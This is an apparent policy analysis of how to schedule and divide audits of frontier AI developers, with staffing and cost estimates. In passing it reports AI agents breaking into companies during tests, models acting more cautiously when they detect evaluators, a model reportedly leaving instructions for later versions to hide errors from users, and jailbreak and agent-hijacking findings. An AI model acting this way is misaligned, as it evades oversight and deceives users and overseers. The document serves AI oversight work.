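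Irregular says it told four developers about the same issue in late July. They went public separately, with Google last. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) puts the gap at seven weeks.

The companies have given different accounts of what went wrong. Anthropic called it a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). A spokesperson for Irregular described the first three developers' cases as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, accepts that there was a configuration error but adds that the models made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. It is unclear from these accounts who was responsible for confirming, before a test began, that the machines were cut off from the internet. If Anthropic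 and Irregular did misunderstand each other about this, they had the same problem as two regulators who each leave a subsidiary for the other to supervise.

Irregular also declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected. It published its own account on 14 August but did not give the total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused it of using ambiguous language that made several break-ins sound like one, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Describing the break-ins both as several incidents and as one is useful to an authority. Each organisation attacked needed a warning, but if a single fault at one contractor was the cause, an authority that received four separate reports might not notice the connection.

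Ordinary sampling would probably have missed the problem. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, spread across six runs. An auditor who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of those six. Checking that the test machines were offline would have been far easier.

A future Illinois audit might not reach this problem either, because the act does not cover a contractor that only tests other companies' models. The auditor could ask the developer for its contract and correspondence with Irregular, but the act gives the auditor no right to inspect Irregular's systems. A plan that checks only developers therefore leaves out assessors such as Irregular, who handle some of the developers' most dangerous tests.

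### Five kinds of gap

The gaps in these cases fall into five kinds, though a single failure can involve several of them.

| Gap | Where it appeared | Remedy for AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: a company that nobody checks | BCCI's unaudited affiliates; Irregular | List every subsidiary and every contractor that handles unreleased models, with a body responsible for each |
| Subject: a question that nobody asks | Whether Madoff's trades existed | List the developer's main claims and any complaints, and name who will test each one against independent evidence |
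| Period: a time that nobody examines | Anthropic's test runs from April to late July | Start each audit period on the day after the last one ended, and make the developer keep its records until then |
| Handover: work that stops when it changes hands | Washington's papers on Madoff | Require a closing memorandum with all open questions, which the next body must accept or return |
| Information: one body knows and another needs to | Two unconnected SEC examinations; Irregular's separate clients | Keep a shared register of audits, findings and contractors' faults, with a duty to alert anyone affected |

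The subject gap is the hardest to close because auditors tend to plan around what they know how to do. After the Madoff case, the SEC Office of Inspector General recommended that examiners write a plan covering every potential violation in a complaint, and that a senior official from outside the team review it. It also recommended that staff tell the director about any complaint they had not assessed within 30 days. The examination office accepted all 37 recommendations. AI auditors could copy the outside review with little effort. If one body plans to test whether a developer's monitors work, a reviewer from another body could ask how the first will know that the monitors were running.

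The developer would have to write the auditor's access to contractors into its own contracts with them, since neither an authority nor an auditor can do so. Before each dangerous test, one named person should confirm that the environment is sealed, and someone from the other company should check. Contractors should also have to tell every client and the lead body as soon as a fault could affect more than one client. The notice could omit the other clients' names, since developers may object to revealing whom they hire.

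A register only works if people use it, and the SEC had one that the Washington team ignored. The developer always knows who is visiting, so it could be required to ask each body for a register number before handing over any records. This would reveal any unregistered audit on the first day. If an authority investigating a suspected crime wants to keep its work secret, only the lead body should see the entry.

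### When is a second check worth having?

A second check is worthwhile if it could find a serious problem that the first missed, and if the same effort would not do more good on something still unchecked.

An example with invented numbers shows how strict this test is. Suppose each audit area has a 10 per cent chance of a serious problem, and a competent team finds 70 per cent of the problems in an area it checks.

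| Use of one team | Extra chance of finding a serious problem |
|---|---|
| Repeat a check with independent evidence | 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 2.1% |
| Repeat a check with the same documents and staff, catching a tenth of what the first team missed | 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.3% |
| Check an area that nobody has examined | 0.10 × 0.70 = 7% |

On these numbers, a second independent check of an area is justified only if the area is more than three times as dangerous as one that nobody has examined. If the second team will see only what the first saw, the area must be about 23 times as dangerous. The theft of a frontier model might well pass the first threshold, but few areas would pass the second.

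The SEC's New York office duplicated Washington's examination of Madoff because it covered the same subject and also relied on Madoff's explanations. Even with Washington already examining him, the New York team would have added independent evidence if it had asked the depository for his records. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart can usefully test the same model for hacking skills if they use different methods. Running the same public test questions twice would add little except a check for clerical errors.

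The second team should say in advance what kind of mistake it hopes to catch, and use evidence from outside the first team's files. It should reach its own view before reading the first team's conclusions, because people who know the expected answer tend to find it. The lead body still needs to know that both checks are under way so that it can compare the results.

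## Should audits follow the calendar, model releases or incidents?

Even when auditors divide their subjects well, they can miss problems because of when they audit. An audit can take place on a fixed date, as Illinois will require; when a developer releases a model, as the EU's code expects of outside evaluators; or after an incident. A yearly audit can leave a fault undiscovered for most of a year. A release check doesn't cover models that the developer uses but never releases, and an incident review starts only after somebody has noticed the incident.

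### How much changes in a year?

A yearly audit of Anthropic finished on 31 January 2026 would have come before at least ten of the company's model releases by mid-November, about one a month. OpenAI released at least eight models in the same period.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| April | Mythos Preview (selected companies only), Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
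| May | Opus 4.8 | – |
| June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (limited preview) |
| July | Opus 5 | – |
| September | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

The totals count Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model because Anthropic (2026) describes them as two configurations of the same model. They also count Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra, its September flagship, on 17 November, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). If an auditor had tested GPT-6 Astra in its first week, their report would have been about a superseded model within three months.

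The table includes only models that customers could use. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so that model would not appear in the table.

A new model doesn't always need a full audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Relying on the earlier assessment is a sensible way to save work, but it makes the second assessment depend on the first. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to its *Release notes* (2026), and the model's system card raised the risk estimate from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

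Those disclosures concerned the break-ins that dated back to April. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 after the first break-in but before it had discovered any of the break-ins. They were found in a search of old records after another company's incident, having gone undetected through three rounds of pre-release testing.

### For and against release checks

A release gives auditors a specific version to test, and a developer that wants to launch has good reason to answer their questions quickly. The release is also the last chance to find a dangerous ability before millions of people can use it.

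In June 2026, the White House reportedly told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, cites a staff memo in which Altman wrote that the government would approve access customer by customer during the preview. Hashim welcomes the intervention but notes that officials had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. An outside auditor checking a model before release would need such a standard, because otherwise the audit would delay the launch and no one would know what result would allow it to go ahead.

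The main argument against tying audits to releases is that launches are rushed. A developer under pressure to ship will push its staff to finish any required check on time, even if the check is worse as a result. The same few safety researchers would have to answer the auditor's questions while finishing their own tests. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before the preview. An outside team would have competed for much of the same staff time.

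An audit triggered by a model's release may also come too late. By then, the developer's own staff and agents may have used the model for months, and a thief could already have copied it. If every check happens at release, people inside the company may start to treat earlier use as safe. A strict release check could also lead a developer to keep its best model for internal use, where the requirement would not apply.

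Moving the check forward to the start of internal use would cover those models but make the rush worse. Developers could also dispute when internal use began, because they train, adjust and test models in overlapping stages. A report due quarterly or within about a month of release avoids most of these problems. It would also cover any unreleased model that is clearly more capable than the public ones and has been used internally for longer than a set period.

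Under this approach, auditors use what they learned about one model as evidence about the next. That is reasonable while models improve gradually and the developer's safeguards can handle models somewhat stronger than today's, ideally those the developer might train in the next six months. If AI systems sped up AI research enough for models to outgrow those safeguards within weeks, auditors would have to report more often.

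The objections are persuasive against requiring a full audit before every launch, but weaker against a short check of what has changed since the last audit, especially if the auditor already knows the company.

### What an incident review can do

A company's internal audit department checks its controls and reports to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses rapid reviews after an unexpected event, which usually take six to eight weeks. These reviews give only limited assurance because the team examines one problem and has little time to look beyond it.

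The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had even less time, with six days on site. Mother Jones reports that the researchers first got two days and that OpenAI later invited them back twice. The comparison isn't exact, because the six to eight weeks include planning and writing. But a team that has to negotiate each return visit can hardly plan its work. An audit contract should set the minimum time for such a review before an incident occurs.

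One review may not be enough after a serious incident, so Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing an area every quarter or half-year to confirm over several audits that the repair is holding before the developer changes or releases any more models. They would not audit every area this often, because each audit takes weeks of interviews and document requests, and they found few documented examples of such frequent audits even in high-risk industries.

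An incident at one developer can also be a reason to look at the others, as Anthropic's search of its own tests showed.

### Periodic or continuous auditing?

In continuous auditing, software collects evidence and tests controls all the time, for example by checking every hour whether anyone outside an approved list has opened the model weights. This differs from basing a team at the developer's offices, though such a team could run the continuous audit. The table lists the options that Gomez and colleagues compare and where they think each one fits.

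| Frequency | Best suited to | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Governance and stable systems, such as board oversight and core infrastructure | Findings may be out of date months before the next visit |
| Quarterly or half-yearly | Model behaviour and the fastest-changing controls | Heavy demands on the developer's staff |
| After an event | Incidents, odd model behaviour, skipped sign-offs | Narrow, and takes auditors off planned work |
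| Continuous | Access, logging and monitoring systems | Expensive to build; needs scarce skills and much sensitive data |

The paper relies on reasoned judgement and does not measure how many faults each audit frequency finds. Brundage and colleagues reach a similar answer by matching how often each thing is checked to how fast it changes. They propose visits once or twice a year for governance and safety culture, reviews after training runs, releases and incidents, and automated monitoring for software settings. The agreement is not quite independent, because some of the same people work in both debates and Gomez and colleagues thank one of Brundage's coauthors for advice.

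Continuous auditing reduces requests to staff once it is running, because the software gathers the logs automatically. But someone has to check the software, and then perhaps the tool that checks it, which Gomez and colleagues call a potential "infinite regress". Software is also poor at detecting that a safety committee approves everything it sees, so continuous auditing should supplement the visits.

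Gomez and colleagues also separate how often auditors check an area from how often they revise the plan. In August 2025, Anthropic described attackers who closely directed its model. By November, it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. An auditor following a plan from that summer could have completed every check on time and still concentrated on the wrong threat. Professional guidance recommends reviewing the risks behind a plan at least every quarter, which costs far less than a quarterly audit.

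### How long does a lasting fault stay hidden?

To compare schedules, suppose auditors check an area every *t* months, and each audit has an independent chance *p* of finding a fault. The fault is equally likely to begin at any time and stays until somebody finds it.

1. The next audit is on average *t*/2 months away.
2. Auditors need 1/*p* audits on average to find the fault. With a 50 per cent chance each time, that is two.
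3. The first of these audits comes after *t*/2 months, and each of the other 1/*p* − 1 adds *t* months.

The mean delay is therefore *t*/2 + *t*(1/*p* − 1), or *t*(1/*p* − 1/2).

Suppose three bodies each audit every subject once a year, with *p* = 0.5. If their audits are four months apart, *t* is 4 and the mean delay is 4 × (2 − 0.5) = 6 months. If they all audit on the same date, *t* is 12 and the chance that at least one finds the fault is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so the mean delay is 12 × (1/0.875 − 0.5), or about 7.7 months.

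| Arrangement | Mean delay, *p* = 0.5 | Mean delay, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Three bodies check everything on one date each year | 7.7 months | 6.0 months |
| Three bodies check everything, four months apart | 6.0 months | 2.4 months |
| One body checks everything three times a year | 6.0 months | 2.4 months |
| Three bodies each check a different third once a year | 18 months | 7.3 months |

Staggering the audits saves less than two months when auditors are mediocre and more than three and a half months when they are good. If the first good auditor finds 90 per cent of the faults, two more auditing on the same day have little left to find. They are more useful four and eight months later, when new faults have appeared.

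The last row matters most for a divided audit. However the teams stagger their visits, each subject still gets only one check a year, so a fault that auditors have an even chance of spotting at each check lasts 18 months on average. To shorten the delay in the most dangerous areas, the bodies would have to check those areas more often, using some or all of the time they save by dividing the subjects.

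The table also shows no advantage of three bodies over one that audits three times as often. Any advantage has to come from differences between the bodies. Bank examiners, for instance, rated the same banks differently.

### Blind spots and temporary faults

The formula assumes that an auditor who misses a fault in January has an independent chance of finding it in May. In practice, a team that never asks about contractors will miss the same problem every time. In an extreme case, each body always notices half of all faults and never notices the rest. One body that visits three times a year then finds its half in two months on average and misses the other 50 per cent. Three bodies that miss faults independently of one another together miss only 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, of all faults.

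Blind spots that all the bodies share are worse, because adding visits or auditors doesn't remove them. Suppose the developer gives every team the same documents, and 20 per cent of faults leave no trace in those documents. If a first visit still finds half of all faults, it must find 62.5 per cent of the visible ones. With visits every four months, the visible faults would last 4.4 months on average. The auditors would therefore record a shorter average delay than the 6 months in the table, even though one fault in five would never be found. An average based only on the faults that auditors have found can be badly misleading.

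Automated checks can also repeat the same mistake every day, as when a script reads the wrong log. A daily test with only a 1 per cent chance of finding a fault would find it after about 100 days on average, sooner than a thorough yearly audit, but only if each day's test were independent of the others.

Some faults end before the next audit. If a fault lasts *d* months, less than the interval *t* between audits, the chance that an audit happens in time and finds it is *p* × *d*/*t*. For a monitor that is off for one month, with *p* = 0.5 for each audit, the chance is 12.5 per cent with three staggered audits of everything, 7.3 per cent if all three fall on one date, and 4.2 per cent if one body checks the area once a year. Staggering helps, but keeping records helps far more, because auditors can still find the outage after it has ended if the logs survive until their next visit.

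### Should auditors announce their visits?

A developer that knows the audit dates can prepare. Sometimes it will repair the fault, as it should, but it may also tidy the records or suspend a risky practice until the auditors leave. If preparation cut each audit's chance of detecting a lasting fault from 0.5 to 0.2, three audits a year would take 4 × (5 − 0.5) = 18 months on average to find it, the same as one yearly audit without preparation. The 0.2 is invented, but some preparation is likely, because banks' reported figures began to change before the stricter examiners arrived.

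Completely random visits raise the mean delay to *t*/*p*, or 8 months instead of 6 in the example, because some of the gaps between them are long. Choosing a random day within each four-month period raises it only to about 6.2 months. After an early visit, the developer would know that no other visit was due until the next period, so auditors should keep the right to come twice.

Auditors need to give notice before they interview a developer's board or arrange a large test, but they can ask for yesterday's access logs without warning. A resident team could make such unannounced requests most easily, but the AI Office could not make them, because it must consult the member states' board before it evaluates a model.

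A model can also behave differently when it is being checked. Krywko reports an experiment from August 2026 in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who seemed to be asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer AI company employees more cautiously. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to spot.

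The bias can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Test results are therefore useful for comparing models but less reliable as estimates of how often a model will misbehave.

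Chiodo told Krywko that auditors must find a way to sample a model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that reading random conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right. Auditors can sample records of real use without warning to see what a model has done, and they can test it in new situations to learn what it might do.

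### A rule for combining the triggers

Audits should follow a regular calendar, because a developer cannot avoid a scheduled audit by keeping a model unreleased or an incident quiet. Every area should have a longest permitted gap between checks, perhaps a year for governance and four months for weight security and monitoring. Releases and incidents should trigger extra checks. A release check in March that covers only a model's behaviour must not postpone a security audit due in May.

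Each audit report should also state which changes would make it out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose naming the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model, and flagging or downgrading the finding when one of these changes materially. Nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material, so the auditing bodies would have to choose thresholds and revise them. Reviewing every small update would take up nearly all of the auditors' time. At four weeks each, checks on Anthropic's ten releases alone would have taken 40 weeks.

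| Trigger | What sets it off | Who may pull it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | The longest permitted gap is about to end | The agreement sets it; the lead body may bring a check forward but not delay it | Full audit of the area |
| Release | A more capable model, new tools or weaker safeguards, or a month's internal use of such a model | Any participating authority, after notice from the developer; the lead body sets the scope | Short check of what changed, with a report within a month |
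| Incident | A serious incident or near miss, a credible complaint from staff, or a similar fault at another developer | Any authority or assessor with a share of the work | Developer keeps all logs at once; review within eight weeks, then a follow-up |

The one-month limits are suggestions. The lead body could combine releases that share an underlying model, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would need one check. If the short check found a serious danger, the auditor should warn the authorities immediately, and an authority with the legal power to stop the launch would decide whether to do so.

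The developer should be able to ask for an extra check but not to refuse one. None of the three state laws provides for an audit after a release or an incident, so for now this depends mostly on contracts. Developers would have to agree in their audit contracts that a body they did not choose can call for a check after either event.

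## What would a three-year audit plan for one developer look like?

The example plan below covers an imaginary Californian company that trains models above the 10^26 threshold, earns more than $500 million a year, sells in Europe and has signed the EU's code of practice. It runs from January 2028, when the Illinois audit duty begins, to the end of 2030. It names real bodies to be concrete, but none has agreed to such a role.

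New York's DIGIT office is the lead body. It has no clear right to inspect the company, but according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), developers must send it incident reports and, every three months, a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The office may share both with other government agencies.

In the table, "law" marks an entry that existing law supports, "consent" marks one that the developer must agree to, and "new law" marks one that a legislature must act on first. The months are the same in all three years.

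| Area | Main body | Fallback body | Checks begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the published safety framework | Illinois auditor (law) | Second audit firm (law) | Q4: November |
| Dangerous-capability testing | UK AI Security Institute (consent) | EU AI Office (law, if it has grounds) | Q1, Q3: February, August |
| Security of model weights | Security firm (consent) | Illinois auditor, under a wider contract (consent) | Q1, Q2, Q3: January, May, September |
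| Internal use of models | Apollo Research; METR in 2030 (consent) | METR; Apollo in 2030 (consent) | Q1, Q3: March, September |
| Incident reporting | Illinois auditor, under a wider contract (consent) | DIGIT (new law) | Q4: November |
| Oversight of training | METR; Apollo in 2030 (consent) | Apollo; METR in 2030 (consent) | Q2: May |

The developer hires the Illinois auditor in January, but fieldwork starts in November so that the first audit can cover ten months of conduct. If the auditor drops out, the developer still has to hire one that year, so the second firm's entry is also legally required.

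METR spends four months a year auditing training because problems can start there. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, left instructions for its later versions to hide errors and unwanted behaviour from users. Someone testing only the finished model might see the behaviour without learning where it came from.

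Eight of the twelve entries depend on consent, three on existing law and one on new law. The framework audit is the only one whose main body has a legal right to the evidence it needs. DIGIT can write rules that require developers to send more information after an incident, but it would need a new power to search a company's logs for incidents that nobody reported.

### Gaps, repeated requests and handovers

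The figures in the third column below come from the delay formula for scheduled audits, assuming that each check has a 50% chance of finding a lasting fault.

| Area | Longest wait between checks | Average time to find a fault | Second check by another body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 12 months | 18 months | None |
| Dangerous capabilities | 6 months | 9 months | Outside evaluators under the EU code, for new models |
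| Model weights | 4 months | 6 months | Illinois auditor, against the framework's promises |
| Internal use | 6 months | 9 months | Illinois auditor, against the framework's promises |
| Incident reporting | 12 months | 18 months | None |
| Training | 12 months | 18 months | None |

Incident reporting is the weakest area, because it has a long wait, no second check and a fallback body that lacks the necessary power. DIGIT could improve it with little effort by sending the reports it receives to California and Illinois, whose officials would notice any that had not reached them. This would expose a developer that reported an incident to one state but not another, though it would miss incidents that were never reported to anyone.

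The teams also ask for some of the same evidence. In a year, the security firm and the Illinois auditor together make four requests for the logs of who opened the model weights. Apollo, METR and the auditor make four for monitoring records, and the UK institute, Apollo and METR make five for access to model versions. The developer could answer most of these thirteen requests by keeping the material in one secure place on its premises. Each team should still take some records from the original systems, because if the shared collection left something out, every team would miss it.

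No month has more than two teams at work, so the load on the developer's staff looks manageable.

The main handover is in 2030, when Apollo and METR exchange areas. Apollo's last visit on internal use ends in October 2029 and METR's first begins in March, leaving four months when neither is pursuing Apollo's open questions. DIGIT should keep the list of those questions in the meantime and ask the developer for progress. The two teams should also meet at the developer's offices before Apollo leaves, because security rules may require Apollo's notes to stay there.

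### Four events that would change the plan

| Event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| METR withdraws on 1 May 2029 | Training: METR from May, with Apollo as fallback | Apollo from 30 June at the latest, with no fallback |
| | Internal use: METR as fallback, then main body in 2030 | No fallback and no exchange of areas |
| A much stronger model comes out in October 2028 | Capability tests in August 2028 and February 2029 | Extra test in October by the UK institute and CAISI (consent); February test stays |
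| Agents used internally break into another company in June 2029 | Internal use: March and September | Apollo's review starts in June; September visit becomes the follow-up |
| | Incident reporting: routine check in November | November check also covers whom the developer told, and when |
| Congress displaces the state laws in January 2030 | Framework: both entries rest on law | Both depend on consent |
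| | DIGIT is lead body and fallback for incident reporting | Framework auditor leads under contract; incident reporting has no fallback |

METR's withdrawal would cause the most difficulty in the autumn, because Apollo's four months on training, from July to October, would overlap with its own September visit. Apollo would need twelve people for the two months of overlap, or it would have to postpone the internal-use check until November, eight months after the previous one. Two assessors can back each other up only until one leaves, so a third, perhaps Transluce, should agree at the start to step in.

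For a major release, what the testers get to see matters more than when the extra test takes place. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around a model's safeguards in general. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before launch, but the institute could not properly test the final settings. The release check should cover the version that customers will use. If nobody can test that version in time, DIGIT should announce this. The Illinois General Assembly requires large developers to publish, with each new model, how far third-party evaluators were involved.

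A second team is useful here because attacks can take time to work out. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

The developer might not have to report the June 2029 break-in to officials in Illinois or New York. Both states count a theft of weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. They also count catastrophic harm, and deception by a model that gets around its developer's controls and materially raises catastrophic risk. An attack on another company's servers that injured no one and caused modest losses would qualify only if the agents had deceived their developer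 in this way. The audit contract therefore needs its own trigger for the review.

Apollo would do the review because METR would be on site for the training audit and might have to judge its own recent work. Four people for eight weeks would have 160 working days, about nine times as many as the outside researchers had after the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones, one of those researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that output from the AI agents they relied on was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident".

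Preemption would leave the AI Office as the only body in the plan with legal powers. The private teams could continue if their contracts ran to the end of 2030 regardless of what happened to the state laws. Some developers might also keep their frameworks. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI published one designed to fit all three states' laws on the day the Illinois bill passed the House. The same article, written in July 2026, called federal legislation unlikely in the near term, but pressure for it has grown since then. If Congress replaced the state laws with a national system of licensed audits, the framework entries would again have a legal basis.

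### How many people would it take?

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, with six people for four months, comes to 24 person-months. The estimate below includes that much work each year for internal use and for training. The other figures are assumptions.

| Work in one year | People and time | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and incident reporting | 6 for two months | 12 |
| Capability tests | 4 for one month, twice | 8 |
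| Weight security | 3 for one month, three times | 9 |
| Internal use | 6 for two months, twice | 24 |
| Training | 6 for four months | 24 |
| Lead body | 1 all year | 12 |
| Three release checks | 3 for one month each | 9 |
| One incident review | 4 for two months | 8 |
| Total | | 106 |

That is about nine full-time people for one developer. If each of the six areas took as much work as Apollo's pilot, the total would be 144 person-months, or twelve people working full-time for a year.

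National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the act will cover only a handful of developers at first. Auditing five would take 530 person-months a year by the first estimate and 720 by the second, or 44 to 60 full-time people. Auditing ten would take twice as many.

The number of models could grow faster than the number of companies. Analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If each of the 170 or so new models took three person-months to check, the total would be about 510 person-months, or 14 people working full time for three years. Many of those models will probably be closely related to others, so the actual workload should be smaller.

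Staggering the audits reduces the number of teams needed. If five developers all had their training audit from May to August, METR would need five teams of six people. One team can do three four-month audits a year, so two teams could cover all five developers if the start dates were staggered. Auditing internal use would take two more teams for the same reason. The four teams would need 24 people with rare skills, who would have little spare time if one audit overran.

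### Are there enough assessors?

The same few assessors keep appearing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed three private testers, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, alongside the American and British institutes. Two of those three are among the four assessors OpenAI invited in November 2026.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model evaluations between April 2025 and September 2026, five of them in partnership with the developer. Only two are from 2026, one of an OpenAI model and one of an Anthropic model, while the two companies released at least 18 models that year by mid-November. The list understates METR's work because METR also reviewed developers' own risk assessments that year, but it seems unlikely that it could have tested every release.

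Assessors are trying to grow. Apollo Research, for example, is recruiting and announced in January 2026 that it would become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. The change may make it easier to raise money for more staff, but having investors would also give Apollo a stronger reason to keep its clients happy.

More documents would not make up for a shortage of people. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, because auditors mainly need access to people. He exaggerates, but interviews do take time from both auditors and the developer's staff.

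### What would it cost, and who would pay?

At an assumed $25,000 per person-month, the plan costs $2.65 million a year for one developer and $13.25 million for five. This is in line with the prices Brundage and colleagues give. Twelve person-months would cost $300,000, the bottom of their range for the lowest assurance level. The full plan for one developer falls between their minimum for the second level and the several million dollars a year they expect for the third.

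The Illinois audit duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. For a company just over that line, the whole plan would cost about half of one per cent of revenue, and the audit that Illinois requires would cost much less. In Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026), Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. His concern would be more serious if other states copied the audit with a lower threshold.

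Public funding is harder to estimate. Illinois will charge large developers fees, but LegiScan's summary of the act doesn't give the amount, nor does Wiley's summary of the New York law give the amount of that state's charges. On the assumptions above, a full-time official for each developer would cost $300,000 a year, so a fee of that size would pay for the lead body's work but not for inspections. The $55 million for New York's research centre at Binghamton would fund the whole plan at five developers for about four years, if the centre spent it on nothing else.

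### The objection that the profession isn't ready

At a hearing in May 2026, an opponent of the Illinois bill complained that it "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist". Industry groups there mostly accepted the bill's aims but called audits premature because no formal system certifies independent AI auditors, according to NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues* (2026). TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. After the bill became law, Bramwell's column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) described the statute as requiring "a profession that does not exist".

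Didech answered that specialist and accounting firms could do the work, drawing on research by a working group of lawmakers, according to CBS News. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by AVERI and Google DeepMind in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts, so it cannot prepare its model for them. OpenAI offers its own lessons as a basis for standards in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

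The critics are right that common standards and certificates are missing. A playbook from a company that auditors will assess cannot fill that gap. Six months later, OpenAI itself told NPR that embedded evaluations still had no standards, Boise State Public Radio reported. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", neither of which exists yet. The second would be modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants, and could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation.

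TechNet's point about subjective judgements applies more to the training audit than to the framework audit. Nobody has defined adequate oversight of a training run, whereas the framework auditor compares what the developer did with what it promised in writing. This is a reason to start with the framework audit and treat the first training audits as trials. It only weakly supports waiting, because few firms will train auditors until developers have to hire them.

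### Would a single lead auditor do better?

A single lead auditor could check all six areas on the same dates with its own staff and a few subcontractors. Most of the saving would come from having fewer people who must learn how the company works. If each person spends two weeks a year on this, the divided plan's 25 people in five teams would need about 12 person-months, while nine resident auditors would need between four and five. If coordination also took half as long, the total would fall from 106 person-months to about 92, or from $2.65 million to $2.3 million. Nine people are unlikely to have all the necessary skills, so the lead auditor would need subcontractors, which would reduce the saving.

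A lead auditor would also be more likely to notice when a weakness in one area undermines a finding in another. Under the divided plan, an official at DIGIT would have to notice this, and that official may see only redacted reports.

But the single auditor would remove the second checks on capabilities, weights and internal use, except where the EU code requires outside evaluators. If it withdrew, work in all six areas would be interrupted at once. It would also depend more on the developer for income. To keep a $2.3 million contract below 15 or 10 per cent of its income, it would need to earn about $15 million or $23 million a year. Apollo would need only $4 million or $6 million to keep its $600,000 share of the divided plan below the same limits.

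For this developer, a mixture looks better than either extreme. The Illinois auditor could coordinate the security firm, Apollo and METR, and write one combined report, while the UK institute and the authorities stayed separate. The developer should pay each private firm directly, so that none depends on the Illinois auditor for its fee.
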